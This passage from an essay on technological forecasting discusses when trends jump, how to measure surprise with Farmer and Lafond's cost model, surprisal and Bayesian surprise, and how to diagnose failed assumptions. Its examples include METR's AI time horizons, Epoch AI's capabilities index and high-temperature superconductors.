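Language models offer a simpler case of a smooth metric that hides an abrupt change. Suppose a model has to produce ten symbols to answer a question and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is correct is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that chance goes from about 0.1 percent to 3 percent, and a tester might conclude that the model can't do the task. As p rises further to 0.95, the chance of a correct answer jumps to 60 percent, though someone who tracked p would see steady progress throughout.

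This is useful only to someone who knows how the smooth metric relates to the task. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei reports that a smooth measure, cross-entropy loss, improved in small models before they showed any success at certain tasks. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text. But he and his colleagues could not use it to predict, from small models alone, when larger ones would start to succeed. A contributor to the discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* made the same complaint about smooth graphs in general, saying that a straight line is little help to someone who does not know which point on it corresponds to a system that can reorganise a large program or design a new pathogen.

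The objection also applies in reverse, because anyone who looks for a metric that jumps can find one. AI Impacts, for instance, decided not to study the number of live fish in Times Square, reasoning that such metrics jump all the time and nobody cares. Kulveit likewise expects some curves to jump, mostly in dimensions that don't matter. Forecasters can address both problems by choosing the metric before the event and saying why it matters.

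Christiano likewise demanded that Yudkowsky say beforehand what he expected if he wanted to claim that events had taken people like Christiano by surprise. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code, might quickly earn something under $10 million a year, with revenue then doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap within two.

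Christiano's guess turned out to be much too low for coding assistants in general. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. This does not refute his general view, because income can grow smoothly at a much faster rate than he guessed. He also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would catch up. Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold, while those of TSMC, which manufactures its chips, a little more than doubled.

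Those misses suggest that he overestimated how quickly competition removes an advantage, but we can only tell because he made specific predictions. Yudkowsky's forecast for Codex was so broad that almost no result could have counted against it. He would answer that his theory is about what happens once a system crosses some threshold, and that it makes few distinctive predictions before then. That may be true, but it also means that the period before the threshold gives us little evidence for the theory.

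### Grounds for dropping the default

A forecaster should not abandon continuity at every warning sign. If 1.4 percent of new data points are large jumps, the odds against one are about 70 to 1. A sign that is ten times as common before a jump as at other times would shorten those odds to about 7 to 1. The forecaster should then take the possibility of a jump seriously and widen her range, but her best single guess would still be that progress continues at its past rate.

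The physicist Robert Ayres complained in 2000 that forecasters wrote plenty about extending trends but had very little theory about when trends break. He did not think any one method could predict a break, but he suggested two signs. One is a trend approaching a natural limit. Laboratory solar cells made from a single layer of silicon turn about 27 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the physics of silicon caps them at about 29 percent, so a forecaster should not extend their past gains for another twenty years. But that limit applies only to the single-layer design, and engineers have already passed 30 percent by putting a layer of another material on top of the silicon. Before dropping a trend, a forecaster should check whether the limit applies to the metric itself or only to the present way of improving it.

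Ayres's other sign is a pair of extrapolations that cannot both be right. In the early 1960s the historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that the number of scientists was doubling about every fifteen years, while the population took about fifty. If one person in a thousand was a scientist, continuing both trends would give more scientists than people in a little over two centuries. At least one trend had to break before then. It was fairly obvious that the growth in scientists would slow, but the calculation did not show when, and a forecaster who kept expecting the break the next year would have been wrong for a long time.

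A known threshold is a stronger reason to expect a jump. Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, which physicists write as k. Yudkowsky points to the difference between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons will have dwindled to almost none in the first case and multiplied to about 22 million in the second. The two values of k differ by only 0.2 percent, and physicists could have plotted a smooth rise in k as they enlarged the pile. Extrapolating the pile's power output would have missed the jump, but anyone who knew the equation could have predicted it.

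Deciding whether to assume continuity is harder when a new mechanism is only a possibility. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger imagines an alien telling someone in 1800 that unknown physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy cities. The person then has to judge whether the first such bomb could also set fire to the atmosphere. Bensinger thinks the history of ships and buildings is almost worthless for answering this, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He compares relying on that history to worrying that a bookshop won't have the book you want because most shops don't sell books.

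Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in part. If one technology in twenty had produced an enormous jump, he would start with a 5 percent chance that a new one will. He would move away from that figure for the atomic bomb on learning that it relied on entirely new physics. For AI he stays near 5 percent because he sees no comparable detail. As far as he can tell, a generally intelligent system could just be a larger version of the systems people already build. Bensinger does not think a general system needs new physics either, but he thinks the relevant evidence is what general intelligence allowed humans to do.

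They agree that knowledge of a mechanism should override the historical rate, but disagree about whether anyone has such knowledge of AI. As long as nobody does, Shah's approach seems better, because it gives the forecaster a number to start from and something specific to look for. The physicists at Los Alamos knew the mechanism by which their bomb might ignite the air, so they didn't need a historical rate and instead calculated whether the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

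A sudden change in inputs is the easiest warning to observe, since there are often records of budgets and staff numbers. Christiano explains AlphaGo's sudden progress by such a change. Individual programmers had written many of the best earlier Go programs, and then DeepMind put a large team and a great deal of computing power on the problem. He expects fewer such jumps in fields where companies already spend heavily. But he told Yudkowsky that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion in all the years so far to $1 trillion in a single year. The forecaster should ask how much output usually rises with spending. If a tenfold increase in research has typically brought three years of progress, a tenfold increase within one year is a reason to expect about three years of progress at once.

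Continuity is also a weak default for any metric that nobody has been trying to improve, because large gains may still be available. American wells produced about 2,000 barrels of crude oil in 1859 and about 500,000 in 1860. Hardly anyone had drilled for oil before Edwin Drake struck it in Pennsylvania in August 1859, so earlier output was a poor guide to how much the country could produce. The price of lamplight would have better reflected how much changed for the people who bought the oil, since whalers, gas companies and makers of other lamp fuels had competed on price for years.

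## How to measure the size of a surprise

Measuring an advance in years of progress ignores how erratic the earlier progress was. If a memory chip is 60 percent cheaper than its trend implied, nobody in the industry will be astonished, because memory prices have always fluctuated widely. An equally large drop below trend in the price of beer would make the news, because beer prices are steadier. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to know how far each technology usually strays from its trend.

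### Farmer and Lafond's test of cost trends

For *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered the cost histories of 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. About three quarters of these are industrial chemicals and metals. The others include transistors, solar panels, milk and electric cookers.

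They tested forecasts by *hindcasting*, which means choosing a past date and forecasting the years after it using only earlier data. For 1960, for example, they would average a chemical's last five yearly changes in cost, use that average to project its cost in 1961 and later years, and compare the projections with the actual costs. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead.

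Their model is a *random walk with drift*. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ (mu) is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. Suppose a factory fire raises the cost this year. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the data would expect the cost to return to the line, while the random walk starts next year's forecast from the higher cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

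Because the shocks stay in the cost, errors grow as the forecaster looks further ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster averaged to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. There will be τ of them, and each adds K² to the variance. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the average by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ².

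Farmer and Lafond estimate that the log cost of solar modules has been falling by 0.10 a year, with K equal to 0.15. With 20 past changes, the variance of a five-year forecast is 0.15² × (5 + 25/20), or about 0.141, so the standard deviation is 0.375. If a panel costs $1.00 per watt now, the median forecast is 61 cents, and about two thirds of outcomes should fall between 42 and 88 cents.

Suppose the panel costs 24 cents, which is 60 percent below the median. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92, so the price is about 2.4 standard deviations below the median. A normal distribution gives a 0.7 percent chance of a price at least that low. Student's t distribution, which accounts for K being estimated from only 20 changes, gives 1.2 percent. A price 60 percent below the median would be more than seven standard deviations away for Japanese beer (K = 0.05) but less than one for memory chips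 (K = 0.38).

The formula assumes that this year's shock tells us nothing about next year's. In the data, shocks tended to come in runs, and the simple formula predicted average squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ (theta) of each shock carry over into the following year's change. The variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

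They set θ at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. This raises the standard deviation in the solar example from 0.375 to 0.49, because good years tend to follow good years. The 24-cent panel is then 1.9 standard deviations from the median, and the chance of a price that low rises from about 1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

Farmer and Lafond's average θ across the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so 0.63 probably also corrects for other faults in the model. Still, it gives about the right spread of errors at nearly every horizon up to twenty years, which is what a forecaster needs. Those errors include several sudden changes of trend that they left in the data. A bigger worry is that they dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, for not clearly improving. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop, so costs that stop falling are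 probably more common than the test suggests.

Their forecast for solar modules gave a probability of about 5 percent that the price in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt. The simple formula would have given a little over 1 percent. For 2024, their method implies a median of about 27 cents. By then Chinese factories were selling modules for around ten cents, or seven to eight cents in 2013 dollars. That is about 1.7 standard deviations below the median, and a price that low or lower should occur roughly one time in twenty. The world average price was higher than the Chinese one, so the real departure from the forecast was probably smaller.

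### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Standard deviations work for prices but not for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country will test a missile this year. *Surprisal* covers both, because it uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p.

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the surprisals of independent events add up. For a price, the probability has to refer to a range, such as "24 cents or less", because the probability of any exact price is practically zero. The cheap panel has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits if its probability was 1 percent, and about 4.8 bits if it was 3.5 percent, in the middle of the corrected range.

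In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, each combination has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance, which is a surprisal of 23.7 bits. Every draw therefore has more than three times the surprisal of the cheap panel, yet people don't change their minds about how the lottery machine works.

*Bayesian surprise*, a term that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi introduced in the 2000s, measures the change of mind instead. Suppose an observer gives each possible explanation h a probability P(h) before making an observation D, and P(h|D) afterwards. Then

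Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h|D) log₂ [P(h|D)/P(h)],

where Σ means adding up over all the explanations. If no probability changes, the sum is zero.

A lottery player thinks there is one chance in a million that the lottery's director has fixed the draw so that the director's own ticket wins. If some other combination comes up, she drops the suspicion, and the Bayesian surprise is about a millionth of a bit. If the director's numbers come up, her suspicion rises to about 93 percent, and the Bayesian surprise is about 18 bits. Yet the surprisal of the director's numbers is lower than that of any other combination, at 19.8 bits against 23.7, because she had already given them a little extra probability.

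An unexpectedly low solar panel price may or may not change an analyst's explanation of why prices fall. Say she is 90 percent sure that panels get cheaper through many small savings in the factory, which would give a price of 24 cents or less a 1 percent chance. She gives the other 10 percent to the possibility that a new manufacturing process is about to take over, which would give that price a 30 percent chance. Once she sees the price, she should raise the probability of the new process to 77 percent. The surprisal is 4.7 bits and the Bayesian surprise is 1.8 bits. If the new process had also given that price a 1 percent chance, her forecast would still have been bad, but the Bayesian surprise would have been zero because she would have had no reason to change her explanation.

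Bayesian surprise is therefore closer to what we want to know about a technology, which is whether an outcome contradicts our beliefs about causes, but it is much harder to calculate. The analyst has to list the possible explanations and estimate how likely each one made the result, and she can easily leave out the right one. In the autumn of 1938, hardly any physicist would have listed the splitting of a uranium nucleus in half, and a calculation that left it out could not have moved any probability to it.

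### Shackle's potential surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought this problem ruled out probabilities for many decisions. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a forecaster needs a complete list of outcomes, and whenever she thinks of a new one she has to take some probability away from the others. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), Shackle proposed asking instead how surprised she would be if each outcome happened. An outcome she sees no obstacle to has a *potential surprise* of zero, and one she considers impossible has the maximum. Several rival outcomes can have zero at the same time. The potential surprise of any one of a group of outcomes happening is the lowest value in the group.

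Potential surprise suits the case of the laser rather well. In 1960, when Theodore Maiman built the first one, an engineer could have given zero potential surprise to its use in surveying, surgery and carrying telephone calls, and also to some use nobody had thought of yet. If a colleague had then suggested playing music with it, the engineer could have added that use without changing the values for the others.

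Shackle's scale also accounts for why no lottery result is surprising in itself, but not for why a player would surely be astonished to win. If every combination had a high potential surprise, then so would "some combination will come up", which is certain. Every combination must therefore have zero potential surprise, including the one on the player's own ticket. The scale can't distinguish an even chance from one in fourteen million if she sees no obstacle to either.

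It is also difficult to tell whether a forecaster uses potential surprise well. We can check whether her probabilities are well calibrated, but nobody can say how often events of "moderate" potential surprise should happen. She would be clearly wrong only if an event she had called impossible happened.

Shackle's method is preferable for a one-time decision when the possible outcomes cannot all be listed and there are no data from which to estimate probabilities. A government asking which uses of a new technology it is least ready for would be in this position. For the price of solar panels, forecasters can estimate a probability distribution from decades of data, and they have no good reason not to use it.

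### Expected and unexpected combinations in patents

For most past inventions, nobody recorded either a probability or a potential surprise. In *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) used about 8.9 million American patents to try to reconstruct what people could have expected. Until 2015 the US patent office classified patents under 438 technology codes, and many patents had more than one. Edison's light bulb, for example, had codes for carbon materials, shaping nonmetallic articles, distillation and electric lamps. Kwon and colleagues counted a new connection whenever a patent was the first to combine two codes.

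Their model predicts how many patents should combine codes A and B:

N_A × N_B × exp(c₀ + c₁S).

N_A and N_B are the numbers of patents with each code, and S measures how similar the two codes' contexts are. S comes from word2vec, a program designed to learn which words appear in similar contexts, with each patent treated as a sentence and its codes as words. Telegraphy and television get a high score because they tend to appear alongside the same other codes. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from fitting the model to combinations that already exist.

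They then ranked all the pairs in each year from 0 to 1 and called the result a belief score. A pair with a score above 0.68 counted as expected, because that threshold best separated the pairs that went on to connect from those that didn't. If a pair had passed 0.68 before it connected, they called the connection suspenseful and measured the suspense by the number of years since it first passed. If the score was below 0.68 in the year before the connection, they called it surprising and measured the surprise by how far below 0.68 the score was. A pair that scored 0.50 the year before it connected would have a surprise of 0.18.

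Of the 95,703 possible pairs, 63,696 had connected by 2015. Suspenseful connections made up 84 percent of these, and surprising ones 26 percent. The figures overlap because 9,131 connections were both, their scores having risen above the threshold and fallen back before anyone combined the codes. Just over half of Edison's 153 new connections were surprising, compared with two thirds of Nikola Tesla's 50.

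Suspenseful connections were more likely than average to rank in the top 5 percent for citations within ten years, and their chances rose with the length of the wait. Surprising connections were less likely than average to rank that high, and their chances fell as the surprise grew. The market value of the patents followed a similar pattern. Kwon and colleagues think that society more easily absorbs an innovation it has been waiting for.

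That may be right, but the belief score is higher for popular codes, and a patent in a popular field has more later patents to cite it, so some of the advantage of suspenseful connections could come from being in popular fields. The score is also a rank, so 0.68 doesn't mean a 68 percent chance, and we can't convert it into bits. And since two thirds of all possible pairs eventually connected, many of the "surprising" connections may just have come earlier than the model predicted, which would make them more like the Soviet bomb of 1949 than the discovery of fission.

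Shi (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, is more favourable to surprise, linking it to papers and patents with outsized success. Shi models whole combinations instead of pairs, and separates surprising contents, such as a new mixture of concepts and methods, from surprising contexts, such as a paper that draws on journals that are rarely connected. The two studies may not conflict much, because Kwon and colleagues also report that surprising connections occasionally lead to breakthroughs, and a group with low average success can still contain most of the biggest successes.

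### A change of slope in METR's time horizons

Progress sometimes speeds up without any single result looking extraordinary, as with METR's time horizons. In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon, the length of task a model has an even chance of completing, had been doubling every 207 days since 2019. It also said the trend might have sped up in 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, on 24 November. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days, it would have reached 60 × 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes, by that date. METR measured 320 minutes, which the old trend would have taken another 0.6 years to reach.

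The measurement behind this apparent departure from the old trend is very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 109 to 1,225, so the model could have been on the old trend or below it. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised the estimate by 11 percent to 320 minutes and lowered the upper limit from about 20 hours to about 12. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

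In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent, that horizon was 256 minutes and the model's lead over the trend was about 0.4 years. METR describes the typical uncertainty as a factor of two in each direction. If the estimates for both Claude models had independent errors of that size, the gap between 150 and 320 minutes would be only about 1.5 standard deviations, even before allowing for any doubt about the 207 days.

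The fitted curve causes trouble of its own. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the curve gave 12 hours. METR then pretended that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, but the estimate *fell* to 9 hours. In reality the model had failed a few very easy tasks, which forced the curve to be shallow and pushed the 50 percent point further out. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate even more, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

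Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. He is right to be careful about the size of the latest jump, but the 207-day trend implied only about 3.2 hours by then, below the bottom of the interval.

Measurements have since become harder to make. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then used. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that these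 results put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | Hours implied by the 207-day trend | Hours measured | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 | 12 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.4 | about 40 | 1.5 |

The three figures come from different versions of METR's method, so the last column is rough. The lead still keeps growing, as expected if the slope has changed. After a one-off jump, it would have stayed about the same. With a doubling time of 110 days instead of 207, each year adds about 0.9 years to the lead.

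None of these models comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a substantial jump. At one doubling every 207 days, ten years of progress is nearly 18 doublings, or a factor of about 200,000. To qualify, a model would have had to jump from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a century of full-time work. The price of Japanese beer fell by about 3 percent a year, so ten years of progress there is a drop of only a quarter. Even if AI's doubling time had permanently shortened from 207 days to 110, the horizon would need more than eleven years to get ten years ahead of the old trend.

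For a fast-moving field, it makes more sense to count doublings or standard deviations. Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings ahead. The number of standard deviations depends on how noisy we expect such a fast trend to be. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies whose costs fell fastest were also the most erratic, with K rising roughly in line with the rate of improvement. If that pattern held for AI, K would be almost 1, and Opus 4.5 would have been less than one standard deviation ahead. This extrapolates a result about costs well beyond its data, but it suggests that a forecaster should have put a very wide range around 150 minutes.

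She would also have needed to be clear about what the horizon measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is seldom true of a researcher's work. So a forecaster who had extrapolated METR's chart to ordinary research could have been surprised by how slow progress was, even though the chart itself was running ahead of its old trend that year.

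### When did AI progress speed up?

Epoch AI has looked for the change of slope in a broader measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that METR's horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

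The older rate is less certain than the newer one because early models had taken fewer of the tests. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, a width equal to more than two years of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023. The scores may also change again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to a Bayesian method for calculating the index in November 2026.

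Choosing the date of a change by looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an analyst tests whether progress sped up on a date she picked beforehand. With the usual 5 percent test, she has a 5 percent chance of finding a change when nothing happened. If she instead tried ten dates and reported the one with the biggest change, and the tests were independent, the risk of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Tests of real dates aren't independent, because tests of neighbouring months use almost the same data, but trying every possible date still raises the risk far above 5 percent.

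The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. For a change in the average growth rate at a date picked in advance, the usual test statistic has to exceed 3.84. If the date could be anywhere in the middle 70 percent of a long series, the threshold rises to nearly 9. An analyst who searched for the best date but kept the 3.84 threshold would report a change in about a third of series that had none. Shocks that come in runs, like those in Farmer and Lafond's data, make false alarms even more common, because a few good years in a row look like a new trend.

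We should therefore not read much into April 2024 as a date, but the speed-up itself has better support. Epoch AI later divided the data at September 2024, a date it took from OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, rather than from a search of the scores. The index has gained about 14 points a year since then, including models from 2026 that came out after the first analysis. If the acceleration had been only a result of where Epoch AI divided the data, these new models should have fallen back towards the old rate.

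Epoch AI's comparison of curves on four measures also guards against mistaking noise for a break in the trend, since a break that only fits noise will usually predict later data badly. The one measure that showed no acceleration comes from WeirdML, a benchmark on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

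Whether progress sped up in April or September matters for explaining why it did. If April is right, the acceleration began five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

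## How to find out which causal assumption failed

A forecast can be badly wrong because somebody misread an instrument, the metric fluctuated as it always had, a government spent far more than expected, or the forecaster misunderstood how the technology works. It makes sense to check these explanations in that order. The early checks are usually easier, and if one of them explains the whole error, the forecaster has no reason to give up a theory that has worked so far.

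### The order of the checks

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a lead-based compound, LK-99, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, and every established one needs extreme cooling or very high pressure. Within weeks, other laboratories traced the compound's sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity whose resistance falls sharply at about the temperature the team had reported. The impurity explained the measurement without any change to theory.

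Checking the measurement includes making sure that the forecast and the result refer to the same quantity. For example, part of the gap between the forecasts for the MATH benchmark and Minerva's score came from letting the model answer each problem dozens of times.

If the measurement holds up, the next step is to check whether the outcome lay within normal variation. A forecaster can look this up if the forecast included a full distribution, but if it was a single number, they have to work out how far the metric has usually deviated from its trend.

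Inputs such as money, staff and production come next. Suppose a forecaster believes that a battery's cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. She expects one doubling by 2030, which would take the cost from $100 to $80. Instead, production doubles three times and the cost falls to $51. Her rule predicts that cost for three doublings ($100 × 0.8³), so she was right about the cause and only underestimated production. If the cost had fallen to $30, the extra production would explain the drop from $80 to $51, but not the drop from $51 to $30. She would then have reason to suspect that she had misunderstood the mechanism or assumed a limit that does not exist.

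The key test is whether an informed observer, told the true inputs in advance, would have predicted the outcome. This is harder to apply than it sounds because someone has to decide what counts as an input. If new knowledge counts, almost every surprise becomes a mistake about inputs. For example, a physicist who learned in 1935 that uranium nuclei can split might well have predicted the bomb. The inputs should be things we can describe without mentioning the discovery, such as budgets and production figures.

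Hindsight also makes the failed assumption harder to identify, because people who know the outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. The best protection is a conditional forecast written down beforehand, such as "if production doubles three times, the cost will be between $40 and $65". Without one, an analyst can apply a fixed formula to the old data and feed in the true inputs, which leaves less room for judgement.

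### Hendry's three kinds of unpredictability

Economists face the same problem when a forecast of inflation or exports fails. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon distinguish three kinds of unpredictability.

*Intrinsic* unpredictability is ordinary variation within a known distribution. As with a fair roulette wheel, no information available beforehand changes the odds. *Instance* unpredictability comes from a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are rare but more common than in a normal distribution. People may know that an extreme outcome will happen eventually, but not when or how large it will be. *Extrinsic* unpredictability comes from an unexpected shift in the distribution. The most damaging shifts are usually changes in its average, which economists call location shifts.

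If a forecaster allowed for fat tails, neither ordinary variation nor an outlier shows that they misunderstood the causes. A shift means that an input or the mechanism has changed. Hendry and Mizon treat mismeasured data as a separate reason for failure, because forecasters often have only provisional figures for the present.

We can't tell from a single result whether it is an outlier or part of a shift, but we usually can from the next few. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of landing at least s standard deviations from the average is at most 1/s². So an outcome ten standard deviations out has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. After a shift, results cluster around a new average, so one after another will look extreme by the old standard. According to *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability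 and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017), investment managers in the financial crisis complained of one many-standard-deviation event after another because they were still measuring from the old average.

The distinction depends on whether we look at a level or at its yearly changes. If a chip's cost halves in one year and then resumes its usual decline, the yearly changes contain one outlier, but the cost stays permanently below its old trend. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, every shock has this lasting effect.

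A shift is easy to model afterwards. Suppose an analyst describes a metric as

y = a + bt + cS,

where t is the year and S is 0 before the shift and 1 after it. Once the shift has happened, she can choose the date at which S changes and the value of c that best fit the data, and her model will pass neatly through the jump. Before the shift, she knew neither the date nor c. The fitted model also gives no reason for the jump, since S is only a label for "after it happened".

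Replacing S with a real cause improves the explanation but may not help the forecast. Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices, which help explain inflation but are at least as hard to forecast. Hendry (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, makes the general point that a variable can greatly improve a model's fit to a past shift without improving its forecasts, if nobody can forecast the variable. Someone who understands why battery costs follow production can still forecast costs wrongly if a government unexpectedly subsidises electric cars.

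Hendry and Mizon leave open the possibility of foreseeing shifts. A break in an outcome requires a break in something that causes it, so a forecaster who watches the causes may get some warning. Hendry and Mizon mention surveys, internet searches and prediction markets as possible sources. Watching the causes helps only if somebody already suspects which one to watch. Before 1986, for example, nobody was tracking the prospects of copper-based ceramics as superconductors.

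### Superconductors in 1986 and 1987

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. The previous record was 23 kelvin (Bussmann-Holder and Keller, 2019, *High-temperature superconductors*). Early in 1987 an American team replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin.

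Physicists had theoretical reasons to expect a low ceiling. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity by the pairing of electrons. An electron moving through a metal slightly distorts the crystal, and the distortion attracts another electron. In the simplest version of their theory, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts is

T = 1.13 D e^(−1/λ),

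where D is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, and λ (lambda) is the strength of the attraction. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* notes that D is around room temperature in many metals, which keeps T low. With D at 300 kelvin and λ at 0.3, for instance, T is about 12 kelvin.

A stronger attraction would raise T, but in 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued that this too had a limit. If the attraction became too strong, the crystal would be unstable and its electrons would bunch into a fixed pattern. Using a model that smears the atoms' charge into a uniform background, they calculated a maximum of about 10 kelvin, according to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*. William McMillan had calculated a maximum of 30 to 40 kelvin, but he based it on how strongly electrons and vibrations interacted in the materials he had studied, so it could not rule out a higher T in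 a new material.

Vitaly Ginzburg's group in Moscow disputed the ceiling, arguing that Cohen and Anderson had misunderstood what stability requires. Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, reports that Cohen later accepted the criticism and that Anderson never did. But by 1986 most physicists believed that the usual mechanism could not work above 30 or 40 kelvin. According to *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), many even thought that a complete theory ought to predict a "sensible" limit of around 30 kelvin. This should have made them suspicious, because 30 kelvin was only a little above the record, and a theory judged by whether it reproduces the present record is little help in predicting how far the record will rise.

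The 1986 result passes the checks fairly quickly. Earlier reports of high-temperature superconductivity had often been false, and Bednorz and Müller called theirs only "possible". By the end of the year, a group in Tokyo had confirmed that the material also expelled magnetic fields, the other mark of a superconductor.

Someone looking only at the curve of record superconducting temperatures in 1986 might have taken the new record of 35 kelvin for normal variation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts that jump at 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a compound of niobium and nitrogen had produced a jump of 14 years in 1941, so the new record could have been another outlier. Records of 93 and 105 kelvin followed within about a year, the first of them a jump of 140 years. Three results so far above the old trend, all from similar materials,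 are what Hendry would expect from a shift.

A wrong assumption about inputs doesn't explain the surprise. Bednorz and Müller didn't have a large budget, and an observer who knew in 1985 exactly how much IBM would spend on their work would still have expected a record temperature for superconductivity between 20 and 30 kelvin. The mistake must have been in the assumed mechanism or the assumed limit.

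The second jump was larger than the first but less surprising, so measuring surprise by the size of the jump would put most of it in the wrong year. By early 1987 laboratories around the world were working on these ceramics, so the inputs had changed enormously. The American team had also found that squeezing the lanthanum compound raised its transition temperature to about 50 kelvin. This gave them a reason to try yttrium, a smaller atom that would squeeze the crystal from inside. Few of them can have expected 93 kelvin, but a specialist who knew about the worldwide effort would surely have expected the record to rise again.

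Even the optimists expected the wrong cause. Ginzburg and the American physicist William Little suggested in 1964 that something other than vibrations might bind electrons at much higher temperatures. But Sadovskii writes that nobody has made their mechanism work, and that the copper ceramics owed little to it. So the discovery surprised informed people on both sides of the argument about the ceiling.

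It took much longer to work out which assumption had failed. Either vibrations could bind electrons at higher temperatures than theorists believed, or something else was binding them. Most physicists still accepted the theorists' ceiling, so they concluded that something else was responsible and started what Sadovskii calls a "great race" for new mechanisms. They were probably right about the copper ceramics, where magnetic effects are a leading candidate, but their reasoning relied partly on a ceiling that was wrong.

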